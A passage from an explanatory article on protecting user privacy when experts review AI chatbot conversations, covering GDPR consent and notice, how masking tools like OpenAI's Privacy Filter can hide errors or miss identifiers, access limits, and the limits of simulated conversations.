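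Constantin applies the ruling to OpenAI and concludes that the company's duty to inform people began when it collected each conversation. That follows from the Court's reasoning, but the ruling did not consider whether a clause on a help page is enough. Informing people differs from getting their permission. The GDPR requires a legal basis for using personal data, which can be consent but doesn't have to be, and sets stricter conditions for health data.

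The ruling may also matter to experts, because the Court treated personal opinions as closely linked to the people who express them. A pharmacist's comments on an AI answer are therefore probably her own personal data as long as the developer can identify her. Developers have good reasons to keep each expert's name, profession and ratings together, but they should tell the experts they are doing so.

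### What each protection costs the reviewer

Asking users for consent changes which conversations experts can read. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's conversations are about mental health, and 20% of those users agree to human review, compared with 60% of everyone else. An expert who reads 100 of the available conversations at random will see about two on mental health instead of five. Including conversations unless users opt out would usually keep more of them, but it is fair only if users know that reviewers may read what they write. A short notice beside the message box would tell them more reliably than a help page.

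**Removing identifying details** can hide mistakes from reviewers. OpenAI has released Privacy Filter, a small model that masks eight kinds of private information, including names, addresses, dates and account numbers. In the company's example, an email's sender and recipient get the same placeholder. With that kind of masking, a reviewer might not have noticed that Hyperscribe had attributed the psychiatric history of a patient's father to the patient herself. If the software had masked both dates, the hospital pharmacist could not have complained that a potassium result was Monday's.

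Better replacements keep the relationships between people and the intervals between dates:

| Original | Simple masking | Masking that keeps the context |
|---|---|---|
| Potassium was 3.9 on 7 September and 2.9 on 9 September | Potassium was 3.9 on DATE and 2.9 on DATE | Potassium was 3.9 on day 1 and 2.9 on day 3 |
| Anna is well, but Tom has depression | NAME is well, but NAME has depression | The patient is well, but her father has depression |

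Masking also misses some personal details. On a standard benchmark, Privacy Filter found 98% of them. If the filter has a 2% chance of missing each detail, it will miss at least one in about 18% of conversations that contain ten. OpenAI warns that the filter is not an anonymisation tool and can miss uncommon identifiers, especially in short texts. Even after the software has removed every person's name, a rare disease and a small employer might together identify someone.

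The filter can perform much worse on unfamiliar material. In one test on specialised text, its combined score for accuracy and completeness was 54% before extra training and 96% afterwards. A hospital should therefore have someone check a sample of its own masked conversations before showing them to outsiders.

**Access limits** reduce the number of people who see each conversation, but they slow the work down. An expert who can read conversations only inside a secure system can't forward a puzzling one to a colleague, and a second rater needs permission too. One compromise is to show the expert the masked conversation first and let her open the patient's record only when she can't reach a verdict, with the software logging each time she opens it. This gives her more context in the few cases that need it, though she may reach a verdict without realising that something is missing. For hospital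 data, it also helps to choose reviewers who already work at the hospital and have a duty of confidentiality.

**Staged or simulated conversations** expose no real user, and the developer can include rare emergencies on purpose. They are useful for training reviewers, drafting criteria and testing known failures. But they can't show how often a system fails in real use, because the developer chose what the pretend users would ask. The teaching-chatbot team used an LLM judge, which rated its simulated teachers' dialogues good to excellent, but the experts who had to answer those simulated teachers still found the same problems recurring.
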